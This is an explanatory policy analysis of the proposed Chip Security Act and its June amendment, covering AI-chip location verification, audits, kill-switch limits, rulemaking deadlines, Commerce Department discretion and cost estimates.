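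### Kill switches and geofencing

The 2025 House bill ordered Commerce to study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and to verify what work chips were doing. It did not order Commerce to require kill switches, but if Commerce found any of the mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years of finishing the study.

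The June amendment doesn't name either of these in the study it requires. Commerce must examine ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, which could include them. For each method, Commerce must estimate the effect on a chip's performance, the risk of new security flaws and the cost of defeating the method on a large scale. The cost estimate would help show whether a method could deter smugglers.

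The amendment also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. This protects chipmakers, but less than a ban would, because another clause preserves whatever powers Commerce has under other laws. To rule out kill switches entirely, Congress could write that Commerce "may not require" them.

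### Serial numbers, a register and new hardware

Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, wants every exported chip to be "tagged" to show which country it has gone to. Neither the 2025 House bill nor the June amendment requires a tag or mentions serial numbers, but in practice Commerce would almost certainly need serial numbers. An auditor can't confirm that 1,000 particular GPUs are present without a list of their identifiers, and a landmark server's timing measurements have to be matched to particular chips.

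All three texts would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a central record of each chip's location and current end user. Rehman criticises making this optional because the record would help with enforcement now and could help verify an international treaty later. The 2025 House bill would have let Commerce demand information for the record only from companies with export licences or other authorisations. The June amendment would extend this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. This is an improvement because it would cover resellers that have never applied for a licence.

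The Congressional Budget Office estimated the costs of the committee text in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It expects companies to have the required information readily available, and it puts the total cost to companies without licences below $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats such a duty as a major burden. Nvidia and Dell have good records, but the estimate is probably too optimistic about small resellers, who may not know who is using a server they sold to another reseller.

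No version clearly requires new hardware. The 2025 House bill allowed hardware mechanisms, but it limited Commerce to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law. It also allowed only 180 days, which is too short to redesign a GPU. A software check on a recent Nvidia GPU would fit all three versions. Older chips without a suitable device key would need another method, such as an audit.

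### The trouble with "periodic" audits

Rehman mainly objects that the Act calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. If an audit took place on the same date every year, a dishonest data centre would have a year to prepare for it. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones.

The word doesn't prevent surprise visits either, so Commerce could require them by regulation. But the definition has other gaps that may matter more. It leaves out who does the audit, how many chips the auditor must check and whether the chips have to be switched on. It also includes "inventories", which could mean a customer's count of its own servers.

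These details matter because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared dummy servers for the manufacturer's own audit. A rule that accepted any periodic audit might have accepted that one. A better rule would require the auditor to choose a random sample of chips at short notice and request a signed report from each.

### Is a year too long?

The deadlines began to grow soon after the bill appeared. An amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), which Huizenga drafted that August, had already extended the deadline for the reporting duty from 180 days to one year. The committee text then allowed a year for the main requirement too. If the June timetable became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to meet these dates:

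| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 29 July 2027 |
| Publish proposed regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| Publish the final rule and require mechanisms | 31 December 2027 |
| Finish the first study of stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants any | End of 2030 |

Under the 2025 bills, the first mechanisms would have been due by 29 June 2027. Rehman thinks the longer timetable is far too slow given how fast AI is advancing. Rehman also assumes that the Semiconductor Industry Association was mainly responsible for the extension, which is a guess, though the association did oppose the committee text.

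Chip companies have reasonable grounds for wanting more time. They say the technology is new and nobody has tried it on a global scale. A hurried firmware update could introduce a security flaw into thousands of data centres, and a company operating in 30 countries would have to check 30 sets of privacy laws. Under the June timetable, companies would also have only 95 days between first seeing the proposed regulations and having to comply, if Commerce used all the time allowed and the final rule included no transition period.

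The June amendment, like the earlier texts, limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, so no one needs to invent new ones during the year. Most of that time is for consultation and rule-writing. BIS can usually issue export rules without first publishing a proposal for comment, as it did with the remote-access rule in November 2026, but the amendment adds that step.

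The dates are also deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner. It could start with audits and company statements within a few months, since companies can already provide both, and add location signals after testing them. That would meet Rehman's demand for speed without forcing chipmakers to rush new firmware. The four-year wait for stronger mechanisms is harder to defend, because even then Commerce wouldn't have to require any.

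### What Commerce would still have to decide

Congress would leave most of the important choices to the Commerce Department. For location signals, the June amendment requires a "trusted" landmark server but doesn't say who should run it, or how quickly or how often a chip must reply. A weekly check with a strict time limit and a yearly check with a loose one could both meet the definition.

Commerce would also have to decide which companies must report, how long they have to investigate a fault, and who may see the data. The amendment requires the department to explain how the rules would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. One option would be to keep the detailed measurements in Malaysia and send BIS only a list of the chips that failed.

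Commerce could also weaken the Act considerably. The June amendment makes the main requirement apply only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in Commerce's own report, due 210 days after the Act becomes law. If that report recommended a yearly statement from each exporter, the final rule would not have to require more. The committee text had a firmer standard, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would still have to recommend measures that would effectively detect smuggling, but it would also have to weigh cost, feasibility and American technology leadership.

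A waiver would also let Commerce suspend any requirement if it found that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with the availability of rival foreign chips. It would have to send Congress detailed figures 30 days in advance. A Commerce Secretary who disliked tracking could try to use the waiver, but these conditions would make it hard to do so quietly.

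Chris McGuire, the former US official, told Reuters that the defence bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A recently exported B200 found in Shenzhen would then almost certainly be there illegally. An H200 might be there legally, because BIS can still approve H200 sales to China, so an investigator would have to check its identifier against a list of licensed chips.

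McGuire also said the bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. BIS adopted such a requirement in November, but a law would be harder for a later administration to withdraw. Commerce would then have to track customers as well as hardware. The June amendment hardly deals with remote access. Its initial study would cover chips illegally "diverted or accessed", but its main requirement covers only diversion.

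The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the committee text would give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. The estimate does not include staff to visit data centres or find out why a chip has stopped replying. Congress would have to approve the $12 million separately.
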